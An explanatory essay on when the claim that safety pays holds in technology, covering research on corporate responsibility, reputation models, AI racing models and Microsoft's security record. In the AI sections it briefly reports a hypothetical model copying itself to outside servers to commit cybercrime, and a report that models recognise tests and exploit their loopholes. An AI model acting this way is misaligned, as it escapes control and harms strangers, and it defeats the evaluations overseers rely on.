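# When the argument that safety pays has held up in the technology industry

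## What does it mean to say that safety pays?

To say that safety pays is to say that a company makes more profit by protecting people from harm than it would by doing less to protect them. Microsoft has made versions of this claim about secure software, Apple has made them about personal data, and companies that build advanced AI now make them about their models. Safety here covers software security, privacy, content moderation, and the prevention of physical or catastrophic harm.

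The idea that safety pays is older than the technology industry's use of it. It comes from corporate social responsibility, where the usual slogan is "doing well by doing good". The political scientist David Vogel examined how far that slogan holds in *The Market for Virtue*. The book's opening chapter, *The Revival of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2005), defines responsible conduct as practices that benefit society beyond what the law requires. Vogel cites one advocate, Michael Hopkins, who predicted that new corporate laws might prove unnecessary because companies would see for themselves the need to behave well. If safety does pay, legislators can leave a good deal to self-interest, but if it pays only sometimes, a company may keep its promise to be careful only while doing so costs little.

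### Three claims under one slogan

People who say that safety pays can mean different things. The modest claim, which hardly anyone disputes, is that a safety failure costs the company money. A company that loses its customers' data has to repair its systems and answer lawsuits, and some customers leave. But prevention costs money too. If a shop loses $1 million a year to theft and would have to spend $3 million a year on guards to stop it, it saves money by accepting the theft.

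In the strict sense, the claim that safety pays means that a company that spends more on safety than its competitors makes more profit than they do. The most ambitious version adds that the company's success forces its competitors to match its higher safety standard. People in the AI industry call this a race to the top.

Each version can be true while the more ambitious ones are false. A careful company might do well for decades among customers who value care, while the rest of the industry doesn't change. The company also may not want others to follow its lead. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility* (2021) points out that the payoff from responsible conduct depends on what the rest of the industry does, so money spent on a more resilient supply chain may achieve little if the suppliers don't make the same investment. In that case a company needs others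 to join in. But when the profit comes from standing out, rivals who match the standard benefit the public while taking away the premium that made it worth adopting.

People also confuse making a safe product with selling safety to others. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston argues that safety need not be at odds with profit. Ralston founded the Safe AI Fund, which invests in start-ups that build protective tools for AI, and points to cybersecurity as a $300 billion industry. That figure shows that people will pay for protection, but not that software makers earn more by shipping safer software, since some of the money comes from customers defending themselves against flaws in products they have already bought. Ralston also concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers, such as AI systems whose aims depart from what people intended.

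### The accounting

Extra safety pays when the profit from added sales and higher prices, plus the losses avoided, exceeds the cost of the safety measures plus the profit on sales lost to delay or reduced features. Every company takes some precautions, if only because a product that fails constantly won't sell, so the question is whether going further than rivals pays.

Suppose a software company is considering security work that would cost $5 million a year and delay new features, which would lose the company another $4 million a year in profit. For the work to pay, its benefits have to exceed $9 million a year. Say that it would cut the yearly chance of a serious breach from 10% to 4%, and that a breach would cost the company $50 million. The expected saving is 6% of $50 million, or $3 million a year. Customers would have to make up the other $6 million by buying more or paying more. If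 they do neither, the company loses $6 million a year on the work.

Suppose the same breach would also do $200 million of damage to people the company never has to compensate. Preventing it is worth another $12 million a year to them. The total benefit is then $15 million a year, more than the $9 million cost, but the company still loses money on the work. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the main reason to doubt that safety pays in general, which is that a company's accounts include only the harm it has to pay for.

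### Where the money could come from

Several groups can reward a careful company or punish a careless one. Customers can buy more from a careful company or accept a higher price. Advertisers can leave a website that shows their brands beside violent videos. Workers can turn down jobs at a company they think reckless, and investors can charge it more for capital. Insurers can charge lower premiums to clients who take precautions. Courts can award damages, and regulators can impose fines or keep a product off the market.

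These channels aren't equally strong. Kitzmueller and Shimshack (2012), in *Economic Perspectives on Corporate Social Responsibility*, surveyed the evidence for each and found little systematic support for the idea that shareholders' preferences or the labor market reward responsible companies. They found more consistent support for consumer demand and for political pressure from activists or governments. The evidence for the investor channel has since looked weaker still. One of the most influential studies of it had found that responsible companies get easier access to finance, but King (2025), in *Does corporate social responsibility increase access to finance?*, judged that finding unsound because of the study's methods. Even the support for consumer demand is qualified by Vogel's finding that few consumers, employees or investors let a company's conduct decide where they shop, work or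 put their money.

Part of the trouble is that the people with the money often can't see the safety, can't act on it, or aren't the ones at risk. Economists have a term for each problem:

- A *credence quality* is a quality that buyers cannot judge even after using the product. Someone may use a messaging app for years without learning whether its maker can read the messages.
- A *switching cost* is what a customer loses by moving to a rival. A hospital that is unhappy with the security of its records system would have to move every record and retrain its staff in order to leave.
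- *Third-party harm*, which economists call an externality, is harm to people who neither buy nor sell the product. Criminals can take over a badly secured home camera and use it to knock a stranger's website offline, and the camera's owner may never notice.

A *frontier lab* is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A *safety framework* is a lab's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. For example, a lab might promise to test whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon and, if it could, to hold the model back until it has adequate safeguards.

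### A test for the claim

Companies' own statements are poor evidence on whether safety pays, because any company can say that it does, true or not. How a company behaves under competition is better evidence. The test for each case is therefore whether the company kept a costly safety practice when a rival offered less safety, and whether it did so without being legally forced.

Each part of the test rules out a kind of weak evidence. If the practice was cheap, keeping it proves little. If no rival offered less safety, the company never had to choose between keeping the practice and matching a less careful rival. If the law required the practice, its survival is evidence of the law's effect. Lawsuits fall in between, because a court that awards damages makes a company pay for harm but leaves it to decide how much harm to prevent. When a company takes more care because it fears damages, safety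 does pay, but only because of the law.

The test can give the wrong answer. Managers care about things other than profit, as Vogel points out, and a rich company with determined founders can keep an unprofitable practice going for years. A company can also drop a profitable practice by mistake. Survival is therefore strongest as evidence when competition is fierce and margins are thin, and abandonment is strongest when the company had plenty of money to continue.

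### What research on "doing well by doing good" found

Scholars have spent decades looking for a link between responsible conduct and profit across many companies. Many of their studies are meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier work. An optimistic one, *Corporate social and financial performance* (Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes, 2003), combined 52 studies with a total of 33,878 observations and concluded that corporate virtue "is likely to pay off". It found a weaker effect for environmental responsibility than for social responsibility. By 2009 Orlitzky was more guarded, writing that "the empirical evidence is too mixed to allow for any firm conclusions".

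In the same year, Joshua Margolis, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and James Walsh published a much larger meta-analysis, of 251 studies. The average correlation between social and financial performance was 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This correlation is positive but very small. Squaring it shows that less than 2% of the variation in financial results goes along with variation in conduct. The link was among the strongest for misdeeds that had come to light, and among the weakest for corporate policies. This fits the modest claim that failures cost companies money, but gives much less support to the claim that a company profits by adopting better policies than its rivals.

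Even a large correlation would not show that responsible conduct raises profits, because the profits may come first. A company having a good decade can afford childcare, clean factories and a big security team that a company fighting bankruptcy can't. Good management could also produce both the profits and the conduct. Some measures of responsibility are suspect too. Orlitzky and colleagues found a higher correlation when studies measured responsibility by reputation than when they used other measures. People who rate a company's reputation generally know whether it is thriving, and may rate it higher for that reason.

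Robert Eccles, Ioannis Ioannou and George Serafeim (2014) tried to get round these problems by matching 90 American companies that had adopted many sustainability policies with 90 similar companies that had adopted few, and comparing their results from 1993 to 2010. They reported that the sustainable companies did significantly better, both in the stock market and in their accounts. The study became a standard reference in sustainable investing, and former US Vice President Al Gore was among those who cited it. King (2024), in *Do Sustainable Companies Have Better Financial Performance?*, could not reproduce the findings. Because the original article left several steps unclear, King built 1,600 alternative versions of the matched groups, and found no reliable link between sustainability and financial performance in either direction. King also noticed that the original article reported no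 statistical test for four of the six comparisons it relied on. The journal has since corrected the article, which had wrongly described a key result as statistically significant.

Research on investment funds supports this. Atz, Van Holt and colleagues (2023) reviewed studies of environmental, social and governance investing and found that its returns were, on average, indistinguishable from those of conventional investing. About one in three studies reported better performance. They noted that findings are more favorable in the wider management literature and in the industry's own reports. This is some reason to check who produced a finding before relying on it.

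All of this concerns responsibility in general, which includes charity and carbon emissions as well as safety. The large study closest to the present question is *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson, Veltri and colleagues, 2020), which followed more than 100,000 organizations in the US state of Oregon over 25 years to see which stayed in operation. It counted injuries that kept a worker away for at least three days or threatened permanent disability. The less safe organizations lasted longer, contrary to what most of the team had expected. Organizations with injury claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*.

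Organizations with fewer than 30 employees, however, gained little or nothing from having claims, and high claims costs were more likely to hurt organizations that were young, small or growing fast. The advantage was greatest among large, old organizations, which could most easily have afforded precautions. Among organizations with more than 100 employees, it disappeared only when claims costs passed about $9 million in a quarter, which almost never happens.

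This is a correlation too. The study controlled for industry, growth and output per worker, sometimes by proxy, and its data could not show why the less safe organizations survived longer. Workplace injuries also differ greatly from software flaws. Still, the result counts against the view that the market generally ensures safety. Employers know which of their workers have been injured, those workers can file claims against them, and Oregon's safety rules meet or exceed the national standard. If less safe organizations could survive longer under those conditions, it is hard to see why a company should expect to suffer for harm that nobody can trace to it.

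Vogel's conclusion holds up fairly well against this later evidence. Vogel describes responsible conduct as a niche strategy that makes sense "for some firms in some areas under some circumstances". The case is strongest for companies that have built their appeal to customers, staff or investors around it, and for famous global brands that activists have singled out. Most companies fit neither description. The market has room for responsible firms but also plenty for their less responsible competitors, which makes a race to the top less likely. Vogel also thought that the extra cost usually has to stay modest. A company may well pay a little more to act responsibly, but the market can't make it take a decision that benefits society and loses the company money.

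## When should a market reward safety, and when should it not?

A company can charge extra for safety only if buyers can tell that its product is safer. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains what happens when they can't, using the example of used cars. The seller knows whether a car is sound or a "lemon" but the buyer doesn't, so both kinds sell for the same price. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrates the argument with 100 sound cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average, $2,000. At that price the owners of sound cars keep them, only lemons remain on sale, and the price drops toward $1,000.

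In Akerlof's model, no one sells a car, even though buyers value every car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. At any price, owners offer only the cars they value at less than that price, and buyers value the average car on offer at less than the price.

The same reasoning applies to safety. If two companies sell similar software and one spends an extra $10 a copy on security testing, customers who can't see the difference will pay the same for both. The testing raises the average quality of software, which raises what people will pay for software in general. But the company that did the testing bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with all its competitors.

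Many companies nevertheless sell sound products that customers can't check in advance. Economists explain this largely by reputation.

### Reputation as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed how a company's reputation can serve the same purpose as a bond, a sum of money that someone forfeits by breaking a promise. To exclude other reasons for honesty, they assumed that no court enforces contracts and that managers place no value on keeping their word. They also assumed that a company that cheats one customer loses all its customers by the next round of purchases.

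Even with customers this vigilant, a company selling at the perfectly competitive price will cheat. That price only just covers its costs, so the company has no future profit to lose. Customers get the promised quality only if they keep paying more than it costs to produce, and if the company's future profit from those sales is worth more than the gain from cheating once.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also concluded that good products must sell at a premium above their cost. An earlier version, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives the formula:

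p(q) = c(q) + r × [c(q) − c(q₀)]

Here p(q) is the price of a product of quality q, c(q) is the cost of making it, and c(q₀) is the cost of making the worst product that anyone may sell. The interest rate over the time customers take to discover the quality is r. The amount in square brackets is what a seller saves by cheating. If a careful product costs $100 to make, a careless one costs $70, and r is 10%, the careful product has to sell for at least $103. At any lower price, its maker would make more money by selling the careless version once and leaving the business.

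The same logic shows when a single precaution pays. Imagine a company that could save $30 million now by skipping one. Its reputation for taking care earns it an extra $5 million a year. To compare the two, the company needs a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which it marks down money it will receive later. An income that continues forever is worth the yearly amount divided by that rate, so at 10% the reputation is worth $50 million today. If customers have a 90% chance of finding out, the company expects to lose 90% of $50 million, or $45 million, by skipping the precaution. That is more than it saves, so safety pays. Small changes reverse the answer:

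| Discount rate | Chance of discovery | Value of reputation | Expected loss from skipping | Saving from skipping | Does safety pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $50 million | $45 million | $30 million | Yes |
| 10% | 50% | $50 million | $25 million | $30 million | No |
| 25% | 90% | $20 million | $18 million | $30 million | No |

At a 10% discount rate, safety pays if the chance of discovery is above 60%. At a 25% rate, it doesn't pay even if discovery is certain, because the whole reputation is worth only $20 million. A company that fears being overtaken has good reason to use a high rate, since it may not survive to collect the later profits. Competition can therefore lead a careful company to neglect safety even if its managers' values don't change.

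Delay also weakens the bond. If customers are certain to find out but take six years, the company keeps its extra $5 million a year until then. Its eventual loss is worth only about $28 million today, so skipping the precaution pays. Shapiro found that slow or unreliable discovery affects the required premium in the same way as a higher interest rate, and gave safety features as an example of something buyers may fail to judge even after the purchase. In that model, halving the chance that customers notice a product's true quality doubles the premium they must pay. In a related article, *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, Shapiro (1982) concluded that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards good quality with a lag.

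A legal minimum standard can strengthen the bond. Suppose the law required half of the $30 million precaution, so skipping the rest saved only $15 million. If the company's reputation still earned $5 million a year, safety would pay in all three rows of the table. In Shapiro's model, a higher minimum also lowers the premium on products above it, because a seller who cheats saves less. But some customers lose a cheaper product they would have preferred.

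### Why software companies had reason to ship early

Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much computer insecurity as technical shortcomings do. Software often becomes more useful as more people adopt it. It costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, and customers find it troublesome to replace. Markets like this tend to produce one dominant company, so getting in early matters a great deal. Anderson judged the so-called Microsoft philosophy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it ..." perfectly rational in many such markets. A company that spends an extra month testing has to pay the testers and may also lose the market.

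A young platform must also attract outside developers, because their programs bring in users. Strict security makes those developers' work harder. According to Anderson, this explains why companies shipped operating systems with little security and left users to bear the costs of supporting them.

Once the customers have arrived, the dominant company may earn large profits, but these act as the bond Klein and Leffler had in mind only if the company would lose them by behaving badly. Where switching costs are high, as with a hospital's records system, customers keep paying even after a breach, so the company can afford to spend more on safety but has little commercial reason to do so.

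Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang gave another reason companies rush software to market in *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006). A carmaker with a faulty brake has to repair every car, so its bill grows with the number sold. A software company can write one patch and send it to everyone at almost no extra cost. The larger the market it expects, the stronger its incentive to release a product early with more bugs and fix them afterward. Customers may well benefit from getting useful software sooner, but they have to install the patches, and attackers can exploit the flaws until they do.

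### When the victims are strangers

Anderson's most telling example is cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. The most important factor was whether the party able to prevent the fraud also had to pay for it.

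Unlike the bank's victims, who were its own customers, people who never deal with a company can't take their business elsewhere. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer user might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machine, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop criminals from using that machine to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Software companies therefore have little to gain by selling protection against such attacks.

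Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly tested the effect of third-party harm in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005). They used an event study, which compares a company's share price after a piece of news with what the wider market would predict. A reputational penalty is the value a company loses beyond fines, damages and repair costs because customers and partners trust it less. Companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much value as they incurred in legal costs, so the reputational penalty was negligible.

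The results are very different when the victims do business with the company. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, 2008) found that American companies caught misreporting their finances lost over seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo, 2017) compared the two kinds of victim among companies punished by British financial regulators. Reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fines, but they followed misconduct that had harmed customers or investors, not third parties.

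The pattern matches what the reputation model predicts, though none of these studies is about safety in technology products, and share prices reflect only what investors expect. Investors have reason to distrust the next set of accounts from a company that lied to them, whereas polluting a river doesn't make a company's products any worse.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) draws a similar distinction in a review of the economics of accidents. Market pressure can partly substitute for the law when a product hurts its buyers, but it does much less to protect outsiders. Advanced AI could cause both kinds of accident. If an AI coding agent introduces a bug that brings down a client's systems, the client can switch suppliers. In another of Trout's hypothetical cases, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts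 it down. The victims may never have bought anything from the lab.

### Whether competition makes AI companies more careful

In general theory, competition can either strengthen or weaken a company's incentive to make its products safe. The studies Trout reviewed suggest that reputation becomes less effective at encouraging safety as rivals multiply or their products become more alike. More rivals can also discourage safety research, because each company has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. But companies with very similar products may compete for customers by being safer, sometimes taking more care than is worthwhile. The conclusions of recent models of the AI industry look just as contradictory.

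*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In this model, each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. As more companies join the race, each devotes a larger share to speed, and the resulting AGI is more dangerous.

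Once the number of companies racing to build AGI passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though they expect achieving it to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that this is because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. That might explain how a lab's leaders can sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions to go faster.

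Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two causes of this behavior. Each lab wants the commercial prize for arriving first, and each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. In Gan's illustration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule set to serve the labs' joint interests, the same progress would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

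Those numbers come from a scenario, not a forecast, and several of the inputs are other people's judgments. If the contest for the prize disappeared but each lab still ignored the danger to the others, over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk would close. The figure falls to 69% if the chance of catastrophe at racing speed is 25% instead. It also falls if the shared danger is dealt with first, so the exact split between the two causes doesn't mean much, but the prize has a large effect in every version.

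The two racing models also differ on what one careful lab can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can sometimes gain by credibly committing to a slower, safer approach, because its competitors then slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partway, and their response depends on how the prize is shared. A promise by one lab therefore achieves much less than a rule for all labs.

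*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) is more favorable to competition. It studies businesses that build products on top of an AI model. If several travel agencies use the same company's model to answer customers, an agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation faces penalties or loses reputation. Having fewer accidents lowers an agency's costs, which helps it take business from the others. Competition therefore leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. They may still invest too little, because the industry's profit doesn't include the harm that accidents do to consumers.

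The company supplying the model may also underinvest in safety. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it recovers only part of that value through the fees it negotiates with each one. Tsoy also finds that stronger competition among the agencies can reduce total investment in safety, because each agency sells less and so gains less from preventing accidents.

These results can all be true because the models differ in where competition occurs. Tsoy's main model has a single AI provider, so no rival lab can get ahead. Each business pays for its own accidents, and extra safety training never makes the AI less useful. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, safety slows a company down, the faster company wins the prize, and a catastrophe hurts careful and careless companies alike.

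Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks by assumption and concentrates on smaller errors that become rarer with more safety data. This exclusion may matter most, because concern for its reputation gives a company a reason to be safe only if it has future sales to lose. Tsoy's model seems a reasonable guide to errors such as a chatbot's embarrassing answers, but the racing models apply better to a disaster that could end the whole industry.

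All three models also make strong assumptions about what the companies know. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that it has become harder to test AI models reliably before release, because the models more often recognize that they are in a test and exploit loopholes in it. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed. Unlike a used car's owner, who knows whether it is a lemon, an AI lab may not know how dangerous its own model is, so even an honest lab might be unable to tell its customers.

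### A reputation that everyone shares

Klein and Leffler assumed that customers know which company made a product. If they don't, one company's bad work reduces sales for all of its competitors. The public may also blame a whole industry for an accident even when everyone knows who caused it. For example, a serious accident at one nuclear plant can turn people against nuclear plants in general.

A shared reputation gives an industry a common interest in safety, but it also invites free-riding. Suppose that ten equal companies share a reputation, and that each could save $30 million by skipping a precaution. Each company that skips it costs the industry $50 million in lost trust, spread in proportion to market share. That company bears only $5 million of the loss, so it comes out $25 million ahead. If all ten skip the precaution, each saves $30 million but loses $50 million. They would all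 be better off if everyone took it, yet each could still gain by being the only one to skip it. A company with more than 60% of the market would take the precaution even if no other company did, because it would bear more than $30 million of the loss from skipping it.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield studied this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which OpenAI summarized in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). Cooperating here means taking proper precautions while continuing to compete. Companies are more willing to cooperate when they trust their rivals to do the same and when safe development brings large benefits to them all. They are also more willing when they would lose little if a rival cheated, gain little by cheating themselves, and suffer from a failure anywhere in the industry.

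Some of these circumstances are easier to arrange than others. When the European Union restricted lead in electronics, a manufacturer that switched to lead-free solder had little to fear from competitors that didn't, because they couldn't legally sell their products there. A shared fear of disaster is weaker, as the ten companies show, unless somebody checks what each company does. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the American nuclear industry created and paid for a private regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry. The operators had a common interest in safety before the accident, but they didn't pay for these inspections until the accident pushed them to.

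### Five conditions

On this reasoning, safety is most likely to pay when:

1. Buyers can see safety, or have a tester they trust.
2. The harm falls on those who pay, and not on strangers.
3. They can leave without high switching costs.
4. Failures are soon traced to the company. Doubt about who was responsible, or a delay of several years, can make a valuable reputation worth risking.
5. An outside body charges all rivals for the remaining harm. This might be a court, a regulator, or an insurer whose cover the law requires. If customers have a 50% chance of finding out about the skipped $30 million precaution, and the discount rate is 10%, a fine of just over $10 million on discovery is enough to make safety pay. The charge has to reach every competitor, or the careful company may lose its business to one that escapes it. When the victims are strangers to the company, this charge has to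 provide most of the incentive.

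## Did Microsoft's turn to security pay, and did it last?

Microsoft promised in 2002 to put security ahead of new features, and made much the same promise again in 2024. The first promise changed how the company wrote software, and it probably paid off. But security slipped in the 2010s while Microsoft was trying to catch up with Amazon in cloud computing, and there is little sign that this hurt the company's sales.

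### The worms and the memo

In 2001 two worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, infected web servers running Microsoft's IIS software. They were called Code Red and Nimda. Victims generally found out fast, and they knew whose software the worm had exploited. They could also switch to Apache, a free rival. That September the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look into replacing IIS.

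Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* gives attacks like these as the reason Bill Gates wrote to every employee on January 15, 2002. The month before, Michael Howard, a security specialist at the company, had spent two hours explaining software flaws to Gates, who then read a book on the subject, Howard recalled in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022).

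Gates made a commercial argument for security in the memo. In the copy quoted in eWeek's *Microsofts About-Face*, he wrote that great features wouldn't matter unless customers trusted the software. Microsoft was then promoting .Net, a new platform for building programs, and Gates thought that making it trustworthy mattered more than the company's other work. He also thought that a flaw in one product would lower customers' opinion of the whole company. So when employees had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, he wrote, "we need to choose security". Gates called the program Trustworthy Computing.

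Some doubted Microsoft's turn to security. The Register pointed out that Gates's own example of good practice, a change to the Outlook email program that blocked viruses, came only after years of public humiliation. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted this as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but gave it a better chance of success than the others because it came from the top of the company.

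### The Security Development Lifecycle

The memo's most lasting product was the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of compulsory steps for writing software. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005), written by two of the Microsoft employees behind it, describes the whole process.

It began with training, which engineers had to repeat every year. Few computer science graduates had learned to recognize common flaws such as the buffer overrun. In a buffer overrun, a program accepts more data than it has room for, and the excess spills into neighboring memory, where it can let an attacker take control. An adviser from a central security team also worked with each product team from the first plans to release.

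At the design stage the team built a threat model. For a program that stores medical records, for example, the engineers would list what an attacker might want (the records) and every way of reaching it (the login page, the backup files). They would then estimate how likely each attack was and choose a defense. The central security team considered threat modeling the most valuable part of the process. The engineers also had to switch off features that most customers didn't need, because an attacker can't use a feature that isn't running.

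While the programmers wrote the code, automatic tools scanned it for known kinds of mistake. Other tools fed the program deliberately malformed data to see whether it broke, a technique called fuzzing. Trained colleagues also read the code, since the tools missed things. Once the program was complete enough for outside users to try, the team held a "security push", in which it stopped to test and reread the code, including code carried over from earlier versions.

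Two to six months before a product was finished, the central team carried out a Final Security Review. Reviewers questioned the product team, looked again at bugs it had dismissed as harmless, and had testers attack the software. No product covered by the rules could ship without this review. The review was meant to show senior managers how well the product would stand up to attack, rather than to give a simple pass or fail, so its effect depended on whether they were willing to delay a product.

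### What it cost and what it achieved

Microsoft planned for 7,000 programmers to stop development in February 2002 for security training, according to a *New York Times* story that USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)* summarizes. If each programmer cost the company $150,000 a year, which is only a guess, a month of their time cost nearly $90 million. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2002) warned that the initiative might delay the next round of products, and Lipner and Howard acknowledge that the early security pushes significantly affected schedules. They doubt that the teams could easily have carried them out without support from top management.

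The early results were good. Windows Server 2003, the first Microsoft operating system to go through most of the process, needed fewer serious security bulletins (public notices of a flaw and its fix) in its first year than Windows 2000 had. Lipner and Howard also compared equal periods before and after the security pushes for Microsoft's database and email servers, 24 months for the database and 18 for email, and found fewer bulletins afterward for both. The most striking result was for IIS, the software that the worms had attacked. Its new version had one bulletin in two years, for a component that Windows installed only if the customer asked for it.

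Lipner and Howard thought it too early for conclusive claims, and counting bulletins has other problems besides small samples. Microsoft had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, so its staff rated those bulletins afterward. The count also depends on how hard people look for flaws. *Microsoft paid $20 million to security researchers in biggest-ever bug bounty payout* (Endicott, 2026) attributes a recent surge in reported flaws partly to researchers' use of AI tools, so a count for 2026 could rise even if the software had improved. Bulletin counts are also a poor measure of how well a company runs its own systems, which matters more now that customers keep their data in Microsoft's cloud. *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002) warned within days of the memo that progress toward trustworthy software would be harder to measure than speed or features.

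Still, Microsoft's security seems to have improved. Ten years after the memo, Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing* reported that security experts inside and outside the company thought Windows had become much harder to break into.

It is less certain that the turn to security paid. Lipner and Howard say that the benefits, such as fewer patches and more satisfied customers, outweighed the costs, but they quantify neither. Since patches are cheap to distribute, most of the gain must have come from customers who stayed or bought more. That is plausible, because the worms were highly visible and customers could easily install Apache instead. But Microsoft's case is weaker evidence that extra safety pays, because the company was catching up with a rival that had a better reputation, rather than holding to a higher standard while others undercut it.

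### The flaw that Andrew Harris found

The account of the decline comes mainly from a June 2024 ProPublica investigation. Its central figure is Andrew Harris, who worked on a Microsoft team that helped sensitive customers recover from hacks. In 2016, while investigating one such hack, Harris began to study Active Directory Federation Services, a product that let office workers log in once to use nearly all their programs, including those in the cloud.

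The product confirmed each worker's identity by issuing a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Harris realized that an intruder who got into a customer's own server could copy the key and forge passes for anyone in the organization. Cloud services run by Microsoft or its competitors would accept the forgeries, and the intruder would leave almost no trace. Forged passes later turned out to bypass multifactor authentication too, which requires extra proof of identity such as a texted code.

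Harris wanted Microsoft to tell customers to turn off the single login until it had a permanent solution. The center that handled reports of flaws declined to act, saying an attacker would first have to break into the customer's server. By Harris's account, a product manager objected that a public warning would tip off hackers and could damage Microsoft's chances of winning a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars. Harris said the manager also objected that turning off the login would stop federal employees from reaching cloud services with the government smart cards they had to use, and would give up an advantage over Okta, a competitor whose customers had to log in twice. Harris recalled hearing that it was "a business decision, not a technical one".

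An example with invented numbers shows how silence could be cheaper for Microsoft than a warning. Suppose the contract would bring in $1 billion of profit, and a warning would lower Microsoft's chance of winning it from 50% to 40%. The warning then costs Microsoft $100 million on average. If there is a 20% chance that hackers will exploit the flaw, and the warning would prevent it, silence is cheaper unless an attack would cost Microsoft more than $500 million. It might cost Microsoft less than that, because most of the cost of such an attack falls on the customers.

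Two security firms described the weakness publicly, CyberArk in 2017 and Mandiant in 2019. Harris left Microsoft in August 2020, and the SolarWinds attack became public four months later. Russian government hackers had used forged passes, among other methods, to steal data from US agencies. The victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft then advised customers to switch off the single login, as Harris had proposed three years earlier. It began offering a permanent alternative in 2022.

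Microsoft didn't dispute ProPublica's findings, but said its assessment of the flaw had gone through several reviews and "was aligned with the industry consensus". Some evidence supports Microsoft's position. When CyberArk mentioned the weakness to a private group of about ten security researchers, most were unimpressed. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had also told Congress in 2021 that the hackers used this technique in only 15% of the 60 cases the company had identified by then.

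Harris now works for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor, and the account of the conversations about the contract rests largely on Harris's memory. But three former colleagues told ProPublica they remembered Harris describing the conversations at the time, and a New York Police Department official confirmed acting on the same warning. Perhaps engineers could reasonably disagree about the danger, and the commercial stakes made it easier to settle the disagreement in favor of doing nothing.

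### A stolen key

In May and June 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, among them the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private experts that investigated major hacks for the US government, published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

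The hackers again forged passes with a stolen key, but this time the key was Microsoft's own. The company had created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. That year, after a large cloud outage, Microsoft stopped replacing such keys by hand, and it never finished the automatic system that should have taken over. A separate mistake let a key for personal accounts open business and government mailboxes. When the board finished its work, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. In September 2023 the company published a likely explanation, soon found that it had no evidence for it, and left the claim uncorrected for six months.

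The board judged Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and concluded that the company had drifted away from Gates's memo. The board suggested that managers consider holding back new features until security had substantially improved, which is close to what Gates ordered in 2002.

The board also compared Microsoft with its competitors. After hackers attacked Google and other companies in 2009, Google rebuilt its login system to check most passes against a record of those it had issued, and began replacing keys automatically where it could. Amazon designed its system without reusable passes of this kind. So Microsoft can't blame careless rivals for forcing it to cut corners, because its largest cloud competitors had stronger controls and stayed in business.

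### Security first, again

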